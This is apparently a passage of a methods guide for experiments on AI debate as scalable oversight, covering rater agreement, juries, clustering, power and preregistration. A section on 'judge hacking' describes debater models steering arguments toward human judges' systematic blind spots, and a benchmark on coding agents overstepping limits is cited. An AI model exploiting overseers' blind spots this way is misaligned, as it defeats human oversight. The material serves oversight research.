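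A less wasteful option is to keep every verdict and give confident ones more weight. Carro and colleagues formed 72 artificial groups of three judges who had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right in 45 groups, and a vote weighted by confidence was right in 47. A difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting helps, and weighting was also ahead by two groups before anyone read a debate.

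AISI leaves open whether using confidence to weight judgments helps, and describes two ways to do it. Developers could give less weight to a rater's less confident choices, or less weight to raters whose confidence poorly predicts whether they are right. The first method needs only one confidence rating per verdict, but it gives the most influence to people who say they are certain about everything. The second corrects for this, but developers must first see each rater judge many questions with known answers, which is practical with a trained group but impossible with strangers who each judge once.

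## Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge's verdict, and often they have only the answer that several careful readers chose. The main evidence for that answer is that the readers agreed on it. Agreement also matters when people code transcripts to learn why judges failed, when they rate the quality of arguments, and when a study combines several judges' verdicts into one. Disagreement among coders is a problem, but too much agreement among judges can also be a problem because they may be making the same mistakes.

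### Checking the answer key

In *QuALITY* (2021), readers who had 45 seconds with each story showed which questions were hard, but only readers with unlimited time could show whether the official answers were right. The untimed readers also said whether each question had a single best answer, had several equally good ones, or was unclear. They earned a 50-cent bonus for each question on which both their answer and their judgment of its clarity matched the majority's.

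The bonus gives people a reason to read carefully, but it rewards the popular answer. A reader who notices an unusual but correct interpretation of the story therefore earns more by giving the popular one instead.

Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. This filter is stricter when there are more readers, and 59% of their questions had three readers while the rest had five. Suppose a question is so ambiguous that each reader is equally likely to choose the official answer or another one. Three readers will all choose the official answer one time in eight, and five readers one time in 32, so such a question was four times as likely to pass the filter with three readers as with five.

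As a second check, the debaters rated the official answer after each debate on a five-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. They chose the midpoint, meaning totally ambiguous or arguable, 10% of the time, and one of the two lowest ratings 3% of the time. If a perfect judge gets half of the arguable questions right and none of those with the lowest ratings, the ceiling on accuracy is about 92%. (Michael and colleagues give 92.5%, presumably from unrounded figures.) The judges' 84% was therefore about eight points below the ceiling. This ceiling is only approximate. Half the debaters had just argued against the official answer and may have doubted it for that reason. A debater can also often guess which answer the question's writer intended without agreeing with it, so the real ceiling may be higher.

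Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, and no domain expert verified them. Random errors in a true/false answer key pull every measured accuracy towards 50%. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a ten-point lead for debate will appear as nine points. A few random errors are tolerable, but systematic errors are more serious. If the researchers shared a misconception with their participants, the key would list that misconception as correct.

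Rechecking the answer key can be worthwhile even late in a project. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a second grader regraded 784 answers and used the web to check the official answers. This check found three questions with factual errors, such as a wrong year, and a later automated audit found more.

### Correcting for lucky agreement

Michael and colleagues also read the human sessions in which judges had failed, 24 debates and 25 consultancies by the published percentages, and tagged each with likely reasons, such as stopping too early. The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two coders match. It is too generous, because two people who assigned tags at random would sometimes match as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

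κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 failed sessions and decide whether each contains a certain failure. The table compares a common failure with a rare one.

| | Common failure | Rare failure |
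|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 20 | 2 |
| Both say no | 60 | 90 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 4 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.29 |

For the common failure, each coder says yes to 30 sessions. By chance, both would say yes 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and no 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so p_e is 0.58 and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. For the rare failure, each coder says yes only six times and no 94% of the time. They would agree on 89% of sessions by chance, so 92% agreement is barely better than chance.

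Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the prevalence paradox. It arises here because most of the 92% agreement comes from sessions in which the failure plainly didn't occur. In the first case, at least one coder saw the failure in 40 sessions, and both saw it in 20 of those. In the second case, at least one coder saw it in ten sessions, and both saw it in only two.

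Kappas for rare categories can fall below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared language models with human annotators at spotting when coding agents had overstepped their limits. One model, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 in one category and slightly below zero in two others where violations were rare.

Some researchers therefore avoid kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out because one label dominates its data, and reports two alternatives alongside raw agreement. PABAK calculates chance agreement as if both labels were equally common, while Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one label becomes rarer. For the rare failure above, both are high, with PABAK at 0.84 and AC1 at 0.91. But if both coders say no to 92 sessions and each says yes to a different four of the other eight, they haven't agreed on a single example of the failure.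 Kappa then drops to −0.04, while raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 hardly change.

A team that wants to know whether its coders can recognise a rare failure should take a low kappa seriously. AC1 is more useful for estimating how many labels a different coder would change. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) specified both measures in advance, so the researchers could not pick the more flattering one afterwards. For one set of labels, kappa was 0.31 and AC1 was 0.60. The easiest solution is to publish the four counts so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

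### Ratings, several tags and several coders

Cohen's kappa is designed for two coders who each choose one label from an unordered set. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, allows any number of coders, even if some of them skip items. Researchers can also decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. For ratings of argument quality from 1 to 5, they might use the squared difference, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 count as a disagreement of 16.

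Alpha also suits studies like Michael and colleagues', in which one session can have several tags. If one coder blames inattention and an early stop, and another blames only inattention, a suitable version of alpha counts this as partial agreement. *Gold Standard Online Debates Summaries and First Experiments Towards Automatic Summarization* (2017) used such a version for annotators who each selected the most important sentences from online debates. Alpha was 0.27. On a common scale, 0.80 or higher is reliable and 0.667 to 0.80 is marginal. Many of the disagreements were between sentences with the same meaning, so the researchers recalculated alpha, treating such sentences as equal. This was reasonable, but loosening the definition of agreement raises the score, so a team that does so should report both figures.

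For numerical ratings, the usual choice is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. It also shows how many raters a study needs. If a single rater's scores have a reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single rater's reliability is r = 0.4, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of five has 0.77, provided their errors are unrelated. Researchers have to choose between a version of the measure that tests whether raters put speeches in the same order and one that tests whether they give the same scores. The strict models in *Debatable Intelligence* would be penalised only under the second.

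### Producing reliable labels

A codebook defines each label, with examples and rules for borderline cases. Suppose the judge in the lease case wrongly makes the tenant pay, although the honest expert mentioned the date of the blockage once, in the middle of a long speech. One coder blames the judge for not paying attention, and the other blames the expert for burying the evidence. Both judgments are defensible, so the coders will keep disagreeing until the codebook includes a rule for such cases. One possible rule is that the judge is at fault only if the expert stated the fact and explained why it mattered.

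At least two people should then apply the codebook without seeing each other's labels. In an experiment on protocols, they ideally shouldn't know which condition a transcript came from. This is rarely possible with whole transcripts, which show whether there are one or two experts, but the team can at least choose coders who don't know what it hopes to find.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* used a procedure that an oversight team could copy. Two annotators practised on one episode outside the sample. The researchers then froze the guideline, and the annotators labelled 120 episodes on three questions, independently and blind. On one question they agreed only 65% of the time. The researchers had planned for this, so the annotators met once to clarify the criteria, then independently relabelled all 120 episodes on that question. Agreement rose to 74%, or about 11 more episodes. Some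 of the gain may have come from seeing the same episodes twice, so a fresh sample would have been a better test of the new guideline. The modest improvement also suggests that some of the disagreement was not about wording.

Finally, a third person or the two coders together must adjudicate the remaining disagreements. This produces one final label for each case and often a new rule for the codebook. Teams should calculate agreement from the labels made before adjudication, because afterwards it is 100% by definition.

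Even careful coding of arguments rarely reaches 0.80. *DISAPERE* (2021), a collection of peer reviews and authors' replies with a label for every sentence, reports kappas between 0.45 and 0.61. Crowd workers can do much worse. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 experienced Prolific annotators looked for persuasion, deception and coercion in conversations between AI agents. Two people who rated the same conversation agreed on 68% of answers, with a kappa of 0.27. Annotators agreed more often with an automatic scorer, on 75% of answers, as we would expect if they were careless in different ways. If all errors were random and unrelated, these figures would imply that the annotators were right about 80% of the time and the scorer about 92%. But people and the scorer may also make the same mistakes, in which case both estimates are too high.

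In the main text of their paper, Michael and colleagues don't report agreement on their error tags or how many people tagged each session. With only 24 failed debates, changing the tag on one moves a tag's percentage by about four points, so a few disagreements could reorder the most common reasons for failure. Their accuracy results don't depend on the tags. *Debatable Intelligence* measured agreement between its human raters.

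### When several judges are better than one

Coders can agree closely and still be wrong, for example if they misread the codebook in the same way. Judges can also share mistakes, and how far they do determines whether a team gains anything by having several people judge each debate. AISI lists this kind of pooling among its open research questions.

The case for pooling judges goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If three judges are each right 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right in 27% of cases and exactly two are right in 44%, so a majority vote is right about 72% of the time. If each judge were instead right less than half the time, a majority vote would be less accurate than a single judge.

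| Each judge's accuracy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | 85% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% |

The independence assumption is the weak point. If all three judges fall for the same arguments, their vote is no better than a single verdict. The problem is milder when only some questions mislead everyone. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* names skill, difficulty and correlation as the factors missing from the theorem. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on seven in ten lease disputes and 30% of the time on the other three, where the dishonest expert sounds like a lawyer. Each judge is right 65% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 69% of the time. A very large jury would approach 70%, because it would get almost every ordinary dispute right and almost every misleading one wrong.

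Agreement statistics can reveal this. Two judges who are each right 65% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, should give the same verdict in about 55% of cases. If they actually match in 75%, they are wrong together in 22.5% of cases instead of 12%. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's voting error as

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K,

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In this example ρ is about 0.45, so three judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.6 independent ones would.

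Language models appear to share many of their errors. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury clearly beat the best individual judge on any dataset. In the same study, a jury of three stronger models reviewed 83 cases in which one judge had been confidently wrong, and gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Either the models share a blind spot or some of the official answers are mistaken. Counting votes can't settle which, so someone has to recheck the official answers.

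### Judge hacking and juries

So far the misleading questions have turned up by chance, but with judge hacking they wouldn't. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debate is vulnerable whenever the judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. An error that affects few questions at first could then come to decide many of them.

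Random errors are less dangerous than systematic ones. A debater can learn to exploit a judge who reliably trusts legal jargon, but not one who occasionally clicks the wrong button, and averaging over many debates removes most of the noise from random mistakes. Voudouris, who works at AISI, shares this concern about systematic errors with others. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* calls them a weak point for debate and notes that Anthropic's research agenda does too. It treats a debate as a way to avoid working through a huge tree of smaller questions, with people answering those at the ends of the branches. If a debater can influence which branch the debate follows, it can exploit even a rare error, as long as it can find that error.

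As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes debate by jury, in which several people judge each debate. A debater who uses jargon loses the vote if only one juror in three trusts it, but if they all do, the jury is wrong more often than a single judge would be. In the lease example above, if a debater learned to sound like a lawyer in every dispute, a single judge would be right 30% of the time, a jury of three 22% of the time, and a very large jury almost never.

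Whether a jury helps therefore depends on who sits on it. Anchoring and the other distortions that Voudouris and colleagues list affect most people, so recruiting more jurors of the same kind won't remove them. Jurors with different training might make different mistakes, but a team should check this by measuring how often their mistakes coincide.

### Voting and discussion in practice

In the 72 artificial groups of three that Carro and colleagues formed, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Most of this improvement came from the debate. Individual verdicts from roughly the same pool of participants were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added only about a point. If judges of that accuracy had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 67% of the time, or in 48 of the 72 groups instead of 45. A gap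 of three groups is too small to show that the judges shared their mistakes, but the benefit of voting remains unproven.

Before the debate, individuals in the two conditions that supplied the verdicts were right about 47% of the time, by a rough calculation. Voting lowered accuracy further, which fits Condorcet's warning.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, a difference of one correct answer among 127 people. In another condition, one person talked with two language models and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. AISI had reason to hope for a larger gain. It cites a study by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues in which discussion greatly improved collective accuracy, and Carro and colleagues modelled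 their groups on that study. But Carro and colleagues' participants had all just read the same arguments, so they may have had little to tell one another. The two language models had instructions to defend opposite statements, which made the conversation more like a second debate than a consultation.

Experiments with panels of language models show that discussion can make judgments less accurate. Carro and colleagues also let models with assigned true and false beliefs deliberate after a debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. Forced consensus also lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop occurred in panels where two of the three judges had started with the true belief,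 whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

For panels of seven judges drawn from different models, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven identical models got slightly worse. In the identical panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). The diverse panels showed the reverse, with 11.1% giving up a right answer and 27.8% a wrong one. The diverse judges also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve any of the protocols. For a team with a fixed budget, finding judges who make different mistakes is probably better than adding more of the same. The team should also record each person's verdict before any discussion, since the independent votes are lost once people start to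 conform.

None of these experiments tested juries against judge hacking. The debaters argued for statements the researchers assigned, and nobody had trained them to exploit a jury. A direct test would let debaters practise against one group of judges until they found arguments that reliably fooled it, then show the same debates to single judges and to juries whose members have different backgrounds. If the juries were fooled as often as the single judges, their members' blind spots would be too similar for voting to protect against judge hacking.

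## Planning the sample and analysing the results

If debate judges are right more often than consultancy judges, the protocol may have helped them, or the debate group may have had better judges, easier questions or more luck. A statistical analysis can show how large a difference luck alone would often produce, but it can't fix a badly designed comparison. Two of the studies already described show how the calculations work and where they go wrong.

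### A ten-point lead, recalculated

Michael and colleagues report that debate's lead over consultancy, 84% against 74%, had a p-value of 0.04. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two protocols were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

The counts that fit the published figures are 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. Overall, judges were right in 201 of 250 sessions, or 80.4%. If the protocols were equally good, the difference between two groups of these sizes would vary by chance with a standard error of

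√(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)) = 0.052.

The observed difference of 0.105 is 2.03 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time, which matches the published p-value.

The result is fragile. If judges had been right in one fewer debate, p would have been 0.06. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from about 0 to 21 points. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all 250 judgements as independent, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they were not.

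### Several judgements from one judge

Nineteen people made the 250 judgements, about 13 each. If each person had been either always right or always wrong, 13 judgements from one person would have been no more informative than one, and the study would have had 19 independent observations. If the judges had not differed in skill at all, it would have had 250. Real studies fall between these extremes.

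Statisticians describe the dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from stable differences between judges. The design effect is the factor by which this dependence inflates the variance. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on whole classes, gives it as the guide's formula

DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgements per judge. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and dividing z (the 2.03 above) by its square root gives a corrected test. For this study, the results depend on ρ as follows.

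| Correlation within judges | Design effect | Effective sample size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 250 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 155 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 113 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 3.4 | 73 | 0.27 |

Most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. A value of 0.05 seems reasonable here. Michael and colleagues' estimates of how much judges differed imply, by a rough conversion, a correlation of about 0.03 in debates and 0.09 in consultancies.

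The formula assumes that everyone judged equally often. In fact, the two best judges handled 36 debates between them, more than twice the average. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke patients, uses a version for unequal groups:

DE = 1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1).

Here cv is the standard deviation of the workloads divided by their mean. If cv were 0.7, the design effect at ρ = 0.05 would rise from 1.6 to 1.9, and p would be about 0.15.

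These corrections are too strict if the same people judge under both protocols. A good judge then raises accuracy in both debate and consultancy, and most of that effect cancels out when researchers subtract one accuracy from the other. They need to correct only for differences in how judges respond to the two protocols, for example if one person is good at questioning a consultant but struggles to follow debates. Many of the New York judges served in both conditions, though not equally often, so the right p-value is probably between 0.04 and 0.11.

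Once a team has its data, it can calculate a clustered standard error directly instead of assuming a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for AI benchmarks in which several questions share a passage. For each pair of scores in a cluster, the method multiplies their deviations from the mean, then adds these products to the usual variance. Suppose one judge is right twice and another is wrong twice. If the four verdicts are treated as independent, their average has a variance of 0.0625. The added products double this to 0.125, the same as for two independent verdicts. However, clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, as with 19 judges.

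With so few judges, a randomisation test is safer. Carro and colleagues used one for participants who discussed a debate in the same chat room. They counted the net change in correct answers within each room, then repeatedly flipped the signs of these totals at random to see how often the overall change was as large as the one they observed. If every judge takes part in both debate and consultancy, a team can do the same with each judge's accuracy in debate minus their accuracy in consultancy.

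### How many judgements a study needs

A team should work out its sample size before recruiting. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. To compare accuracies p₁ and p₂, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 74% against 84%, this gives 257 per condition, or 514 in total. Michael and colleagues had 154 and 96. Even if all of these had been independent, the study would have had a little under an even chance of detecting a true ten-point lead. With a design effect of 1.6, the chance falls to about 30%.

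Low power also makes significant results overstate the true effect. In this study, a lead had to be at least ten points to reach significance. If the true lead were six points, any significant result in debate's favour would overstate it by at least four. A team planning a follow-up should therefore assume a smaller effect than the published one. Detecting a lead of seven points instead of ten, from a baseline of 74%, takes about 555 judgements per condition. Khan and colleagues also found a ten-point lead, with different judges and with models as debaters. That agreement is better evidence that the effect is real than a p-value just below 0.05 in either study.

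The earlier budget compared 400 verdicts from strangers with 400 from 20 trained judges. The next table gives each plan's power to detect a difference between 74% and 84%, assuming ρ = 0.05 and a different question for every verdict.

| Plan | Effective sample size | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 400 strangers, one verdict each | 400 | 70% |
| 20 judges, ten for each protocol | 205 | 43% |
| 20 judges, each serving equally under both protocols | 421 | 72% |
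| The same, but half of ρ is specific to one protocol | 333 | 62% |

Having every trained judge serve under both protocols is therefore well worth the little extra scheduling it takes. Collecting more verdicts from each judge is a poor substitute. However many verdicts ten judges give, they can't provide more information than 10/ρ independent verdicts, or 200 when ρ is 0.05. At that correlation, a team that assigned ten different judges to each protocol could never reach the 257 independent verdicts it needs per protocol.

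### A model with judges and questions

Design effects are useful for planning, but a mixed model makes better use of the data. It estimates the average effect of the protocol while allowing judges and questions to differ. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a suitable version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁D + u + vD + w,

where p is the probability of a correct verdict and D is 1 for a debate and 0 for a consultancy. The logarithm of the odds keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₁ is debate's average advantage. Each judge has a value of u for general skill and a value of v for how much more or less than average they benefit from debate. Each question has a value of w for how easy it is. The model treats u, v and w as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies. In lme4, a free package for the statistics program R, the formula is

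`correct ~ debate + (1 + debate | judge) + (1 | question)`.

Michael and colleagues fitted a similar model without the question term. For an average judge, it estimates log-odds of 1.8 in human debates and 1.1 in human consultancies, or accuracies of about 86% and 75%. The p-value was 0.0487, almost the same as in the simple test, which is some evidence that differences between judges did not create the result. But with only 19 judges, the standard tests for such models can give p-values that are too low, and the result is still as fragile as before. Some of the other estimates are too uncertain to interpret. For example, judges seemed to vary widely in skill when they questioned GPT-4 as a consultant, but there were only 76 such sessions, about four per judge.

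The statistical model needs a term for questions because a study samples questions just as it samples people. Suppose a team uses ten lease disputes for debate and ten others for consultancy, and accuracy varies between disputes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Chance differences in difficulty between the two sets then give the comparison a standard error of √(15²/10 + 15²/10), or nearly 7 points. Recruiting more judges would not reduce this error. An analysis without a question term would miss it and, with enough judges, could produce a tiny p-value even if the two sets of disputes differed only in difficulty.

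The term for individual questions also helps when every question appears under both protocols, because the analysis can then compare debate and consultancy on the same question without differences in difficulty obscuring the effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks with grouped questions. When every model answers every question, most of the gain in precision comes from the term for individual questions, and a term for the groups alone adds little. If questions about the same story are likely to be alike, the analysis should include a term for stories too.

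Michael and colleagues looked for question effects differently. If some questions mislead nearly everyone, verdicts on the same question should vary less than verdicts in general. In human debates, they did not: the average variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall. This check is weak because there were only about 1.5 debates per question. By a rough calculation, it could easily have missed a question effect responsible for a quarter of the variation. Omitting the question term from the analysis does little harm when so few judgements share a question, but it would do much more in a study where hundreds of people judged the same ten debates.

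Simulation is the best way to calculate power for a model this complicated. The team writes a short program that simulates verdicts from judges and questions that vary by plausible amounts, with a ten-point lead for debate, and then fits the planned model to them. The team runs the program a thousand times, and the share of runs with a significant result is the power. Running the analysis on simulated data also shows in advance whether the model is too complicated for the planned sample.

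### A power calculation for a different test

Carro and colleagues calculated power before collecting data. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting an interaction between the protocol and participants' prior beliefs, meaning that some protocols help people with false beliefs more than they help other people. With five protocols and two kinds of belief, detecting a "medium" effect in an analysis of variance required 200 people, or 20 in each of the ten cells. The final sample was 507.

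An analysis of variance compares averages and suits numerical scores. But the study's main finding, the 16-point gain from debate, comes from one group of 92 people who each gave a right-or-wrong answer before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is the right one for such data. It counts only the people who switched between right and wrong answers, and tests whether they switched mostly in one direction. In this group, 19 people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If both switches were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

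The sample size for this test depends on how many people change their answers. If s is the share who change and d is the net gain, a study needs about

n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²

people. A ten-point gain requires 194 people if a quarter of them change their answers, and 312 if 40% do. With 92 people, a quarter of whom changed, Carro and colleagues had just under an even chance of detecting a gain of ten points. The total of 507 participants therefore gives a misleading impression of the evidence for any one protocol.

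### A gain in one group and none in another

In the same study, consultancy produced no significant change in accuracy. We can't infer that debate beats consultancy just because the result was significant for debate and nonsignificant for consultancy. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this inference as a mistake and calls it very common.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, shows that two experiments can have very different p-values without differing significantly from each other. In its example, two experiments of the same size give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, so their estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. The difference, 1.53, has a standard error of √2, so a test of whether the results differ gives a p-value of about 0.28. Most researchers would still call the first result strong and ignore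 the second.

*Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* calculates how often this mistake leads to false conclusions. If two equally good treatments each have a probability P of showing a significant change from baseline, the probability that exactly one does is 2P(1 − P). If nobody really changes, P is 5% and the error rate is 9.5%. If both treatments work and each group has a 50% chance of showing a significant change, the error rate is 50%. The problem is worst for studies with moderate power, such as this one. If debate and consultancy had both raised accuracy by ten points, there would have been roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a significant gain for debate and none for consultancy, before any correction for multiple tests.

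For human judges, Carro and colleagues report a direct comparison only between the two debate conditions, not between debate and consultancy. Readers can calculate the missing comparison from the published percentages, but the result depends on how they account for the groups' different starting points. The debate group began about ten points below the consultancy group, partly because 51% of the debate group held the true general belief, compared with 60% of the consultancy group.

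| Comparison of debate with consultancy | Debate's lead | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy only | 9 points | −6 to 24 | 0.25 |
| Change from the initial answer | 19 points | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for the initial answer | 14 points | 0 to 27 | 0.045 |
| The same, with two more groups of debate readers | 11 points | −1 to 23 | 0.07 |

Comparing only final accuracy puts debate at a disadvantage, because fewer people in its group started with the right answer. Comparing changes in accuracy favours debate, because the low start may account for part of the gain. The fairest method is the adjusted comparison, which calculates accuracy separately for people who started right and people who started wrong, then gives the two results equal weight. Of those who started right, 34 of 38 were still right after a debate, compared with 23 of 41 after a consultancy.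 Of those who started wrong, 19 of 54 were right after a debate, compared with 16 of 39 after a consultancy. Debate's advantage therefore came from fewer people abandoning correct answers, as it was no better than consultancy at correcting wrong ones. Nobody planned this split in advance, so a new study should test the pattern.

The last row adds the people who later deliberated with other people or with language models. Before deliberating, they did exactly what the main debate group did, so their answers at that point are equally good evidence. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about ten points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 16 points. The larger sample makes it much clearer that people improved after reading a debate, but the gain is considerably smaller than the headline figure of 16 points.

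Debate probably beat consultancy in this experiment, though its lead could have been anywhere from zero to more than 20 points. These calculations can't correct for running the conditions as separate surveys with different pay.

### Correcting for several tests

If a team runs ten independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and there are no real effects, it has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten results would need a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

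| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | No |
| 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | No |

Bonferroni would have accepted only the result with a p-value of 0.003.

Carro and colleagues applied Holm's method across all their protocols, which was commendably strict. The correction raised the p-value for the main debate group from about 0.003 to 0.028. Among participants who later talked with other people, debate had raised accuracy by 11 points, and the correction raised the p-value for that result from about 0.013 to 0.118. In effect, the analysis treated two tests of the same question as separate hypotheses and corrected each for the other. Combining the groups would have used the data better.

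The corrected result also depends on participants being independent, but the 92 people shared ten topics. Among single model judges, Carro and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.04 between answers on the same topic. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.04 between changes in people's answers would raise the corrected p-value from 0.028 to about 0.1. The true correlation may well be zero, and someone could check this using the public data.

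The best way to limit corrections is to plan fewer tests. Comparing every pair among five protocols takes ten tests, but if the team only wants to know whether each of four new protocols beats consultancy, it needs four. A single main comparison, named in advance, needs no correction. For comparisons from a mixed model, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* recommends Holm or Bonferroni if the team wants guaranteed error control, because the popular Tukey method is only approximate for unbalanced or clustered data.

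### Stopping rules and preregistration

Michael and colleagues understandably collected as much data as time, staff and engineering allowed, and nothing suggests that they stopped because the result had become significant. But the team held regular feedback sessions about debates that had gone wrong, so it had some idea of how judges were doing while collection continued. With p this close to 0.05, a little more data could have moved it to either side of that threshold.

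If a team tests its data after each fifth of the sample and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of sessions and test the main hypothesis only once they are complete. A team that wants to be able to finish early can plan two tests, one halfway and one at the end, and require a p-value below about 0.029 at each. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

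Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. The four comparisons of debate with consultancy above show why it matters. Each is defensible, and their p-values range from 0.03 to 0.25. A team that chose among them after seeing the results could easily persuade itself that the most favourable one was the most sensible. Carro and colleagues do not mention preregistration.

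For a study of lease disputes, the plan could make the main comparison judges' final accuracy in debate versus consultancy, adjusted for each judge's initial answer, and give the exact formula for the mixed model. It would state the number of judges and sessions, the stopping rule, who will be excluded, and what the team will do if the model fails to fit. It should also cover seemingly minor details, such as how to balance participants' prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues did this by removing participants at random, so a different draw would have given slightly different results. Keeping everyone and weighting the two groups equally could avoid this.

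If a preregistered analysis turns out to be unsuitable, the team can report it alongside a better one and explain the change. The team can also explore the data freely, as long as it labels what it finds as exploratory. The finding that debate mainly protected people who were already right would need that label.

### Reporting a null result

In Carro and colleagues' study, the confidence interval for consultancy's effect on accuracy is more informative than the p-value. The p-value is 1.0, partly because Holm's correction multiplies p-values and caps them at 1, so it isn't strong evidence that consultancy had no effect. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17 to a rise of 12. The data therefore don't rule out a gain as large as the ten points found among all debate readers.

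The comparison between the two debate conditions has the same problem. Final accuracy differed by only 0.8 points, but Carro and colleagues give an interval from −15.0 to +13.3 points. A 15-point difference would be enough to cancel the benefit of debate.

To show that two protocols are about equally good, a team needs to decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant. If that margin is five points, the standard test lets the team claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points. With accuracy around 58%, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would take roughly 1,700 people per group, even if the protocols were identical. Few human studies of oversight can recruit that many. The rest should report the interval and state which effects it doesn't rule out. "We found no significant difference, and the true difference could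 be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other" is much more useful to the next team than "we found no difference".

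## Finding out why a protocol helped or failed

A precise estimate of a protocol's effect doesn't explain why the protocol helped or failed. People who use a language model may do better because they catch its mistakes, or because they know a few things it doesn't and accept its word on everything else. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. But scalable oversight is meant for models that know more than their supervisors about everything, and only people who catch mistakes could still supervise such a model.

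### An early success, reanalysed

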